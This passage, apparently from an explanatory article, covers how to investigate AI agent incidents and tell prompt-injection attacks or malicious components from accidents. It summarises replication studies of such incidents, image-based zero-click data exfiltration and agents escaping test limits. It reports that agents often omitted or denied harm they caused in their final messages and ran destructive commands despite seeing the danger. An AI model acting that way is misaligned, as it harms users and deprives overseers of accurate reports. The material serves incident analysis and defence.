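None of the five models caused harm in the remaining 51 replications. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of these with the replication unchanged, including an agent's mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency. In another 16, the harm occurred after the researchers gave the agent more time or added missing details about the product. Four attacks, for instance, depended on an interface that displays images in the agent's reply, which sends data to the attacker without a click.

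Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, counting any in which some model caused it at least once, sometimes after changes. In the main runs with the five current models, the figure was 57 of 108, or 53%. Neither percentage is the chance that a given report is correct.

Twelve replications never produced the reported harm. In seven, the reports described the destructive command but little of the conversation before it, so the researchers had to guess what had led the agent to run it. Three were based on incidents in which an AI model had escaped the limits of a test by taking a step that nothing in the rebuilt task encouraged. The last two were prompt injections that the models didn't follow, including the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A failed replication doesn't show that a report is false, because the original incident may have depended on a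 detail nobody published.

Even successful reconstructions have limits. Wang and colleagues ran simulations based on public reports, mostly with their own software instead of commercial products. When another AI model reconstructed 11 incidents without seeing their versions, the results differed in 5 cases on whether the suspected cause led to harm. Some incidents are too complex to reconstruct in full. For the Hugging Face incident, the researchers could test only the agents' first step, which was using a shared message board.

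### Changing one thing at a time

A matched control can show that a shared database leads to harm, but not why the agent ran the tests. Wang and colleagues investigated the reason by changing one factor at a time in replications where a model had repeatedly caused harm. Without changes, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of these sessions.

The most effective change was a note after each tool output that stated the danger and its consequence, such as a warning that the tests would delete the live database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models did so in at most 62%. Harm rates stayed at 58% to 82% when the note stated the fact without the consequence, and at 67% to 80% with a restatement of the user's rule.

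The researchers also tried a neutral note of the same length as the warning, because any extra text might have made the models more careful, regardless of its content. Harm stayed between 83% and 98% with the neutral note.

They then took 208 harmful sessions, stopped each one just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times. They repeated this with one edit at a time, such as removing the user's request for the step or showing the danger in an earlier output. An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note did not.

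The researchers could explain 118 sessions, each through at least one edit. The most common cause was that the task had asked for the harmful step (63 sessions), followed by the agent never having seen the danger (53). Sixty-two sessions had more than one cause, so an incident form with room for only one would have lost information about more than half of the explained sessions.

In another 42 sessions, the agent had noticed the danger and acted anyway, and no edit helped. A further 14 were slips that the model seldom repeated. A company can warn an agent that hasn't noticed a danger, but if a warning makes no difference, the company has to take the permission away.

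The company can run a small test of the same kind to investigate its own deletion. It would give the same version of the agent the same task on an isolated copy of the database, 20 times with the suspicious page and 20 times with neutral text in its place. Suppose the agent deletes the orders in 9 of the sessions with the page and in none of the others. If the page made no difference, all nine deletions would fall in the sessions with the page only about once in 1,600 such experiments.

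One session of each kind wouldn't be enough. One of Wang and colleagues' replications caused harm in 1 of 3 sessions at first and in 12 of 30 later, so an investigator who tried it once would probably have seen no harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the vendor may have updated the model since the incident without telling anyone. They propose a dated, verifiable record of which model version and settings produced each action. Until vendors provide one, the company should note whether it can confirm that it tested the same model.

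### Did attacks or accidents cause more harm?

In Wang and colleagues' results, accidents were worse than only one kind of attack. The table gives the share of incident sessions in which each model caused harm.

| Model | No attacker | Untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection | Malicious or altered components | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% |
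| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% | 37% |

Every model did harm more often when there was no attacker than when it faced untrusted instructions, though the gap for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was only one percentage point. Malicious components caused the most harm for every model. Taken together, attacks caused more harm than accidents for three models and less for the other two.

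The results for components partly measure the components rather than the models. For example, if a malicious mail tool copies every message to a stranger, an agent causes harm as soon as it sends an ordinary email. The results may also understate the danger of prompt injection. In twelve replications, publicly known injection attacks on commercial products caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. Current models may have become better at resisting published attacks, but a real attacker can write a new one.

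An investigator also shouldn't use these percentages as starting odds, because they measure only how often a model goes wrong once it is in a dangerous situation. The simulations can't show how often the company's agent meets each situation.

Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained 2%. After an incident, a company will therefore probably learn more from its agent's files, tools and permissions than from which model the agent used.

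### How reliable the labels are

The starting figure of 10 attacks in 72 incidents depends on the incidents being labelled correctly. Two AI models from different companies labelled each incident, and a third, GPT-5.6-luna, settled their disagreements. One researcher checked 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the adversary label and the root cause in every case.

As a further test, GPT-5.6-luna labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the earlier labels. It agreed with them on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents (92%) and on the root cause in 55. However, a labeller who wrote "no attacker" every time would have agreed on the attacker in 62 incidents (86%). Kappa corrects for such chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. It was 0.68 for the attacker and 0.70 for the root cause. The test was not fully independent, because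 the same model had helped to settle the original labels.

Six disagreements are a lot when only ten incidents were labelled as attacks. The true number of attacks could be as low as 4, if all six were accidents wrongly labelled as attacks, or as high as 16, if all six were attacks that the original labels had missed. The probability of attack given the page with unfamiliar instructions could then be anywhere from 48% to 82%, rather than 72%.

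The agents' own accounts are much less reliable. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. A company that relied on these messages would often have been reassured after a serious loss.

An AI system's admission of fault also needs checking. Replit's agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work, and Lemkin later told Fortune that he wished he had challenged its account. When a language model explains an earlier action, it generates new text partly in response to the question, so an investigator who asks why it panicked may get a description of panic.

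Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is somewhat better evidence, because no investigator had yet influenced it, but it can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues had an AI model review 164 harmful sessions. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the danger, but it never named the danger before acting. An investigator can't conclude that an agent had no warning just because its reasoning doesn't mention one. SC Media advises treating any summary of a model's reasoning as supplementary evidence, since nobody has verified how closely it matches the model's computation. The investigator can instead record what information the agent had at each step, which action it chose, and what the result was.

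### What companies leave out

Outsiders usually lack the details they need to check a company's label. Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Half of the disclosures came 70 days or more after the first harmful action. The count excludes incidents that nobody disclosed.

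If an incident report states that an agent deleted files but not what it had read beforehand, a reader can't classify the failure as a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 51 replications that initially failed needed a fact about the product that was missing from the report. They also seldom found the system prompt, the earlier conversation, or the tool output that came just before the harmful step.

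Some of this material contains personal data or trade secrets. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests publishing redacted logs and keeping complete ones for investigators, which would let an independent expert check the label without exposing customers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) draws on the views of 23 experts to propose what a report on an agent security incident should contain. A company would be wise to collect the same information after an apparent accident, because it may turn out to be an attack.

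### When to write "undetermined"

"Undetermined" is the right label when at least two causes fit the evidence and nobody can obtain the records that would distinguish them. It is also right when the answer depends mainly on how likely investigators assumed each cause was before examining the evidence. If they haven't looked yet, "under investigation" is clearer.

Oldsmar seems to qualify. Braithwaite said that a four-month FBI investigation had found no evidence of outside access. How much this counts against a hack depends on how likely a hack was to leave traces. Suppose a hack and a typing error seemed equally likely at first. If a hacker would have left traces 90% of the time, finding none reduces the probability of a hack to about 9%. If poor records at the plant meant a hacker would have left traces only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. An outsider who doesn't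 know how good the records were can't choose between these figures.

The company should also record why the cause is undetermined and what evidence would settle it. If the report says "The agent sent the command, but we have no copy of the pages it read", a later investigator knows where to look, and the engineers know what to log next time. An operator may be tempted to write "undetermined" to avoid an embarrassing answer, but this is harder if they must list the missing records on the form.

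An organization can start repairs before it knows whether an incident was an accident or an attack. A government advisory found that the Oldsmar plant was still using Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting a year earlier. The plant needed to replace it even if nobody had broken in. Software that rejected any lye setting above a safe maximum would have stopped both a hacker and an operator who left in two extra zeros by mistake.
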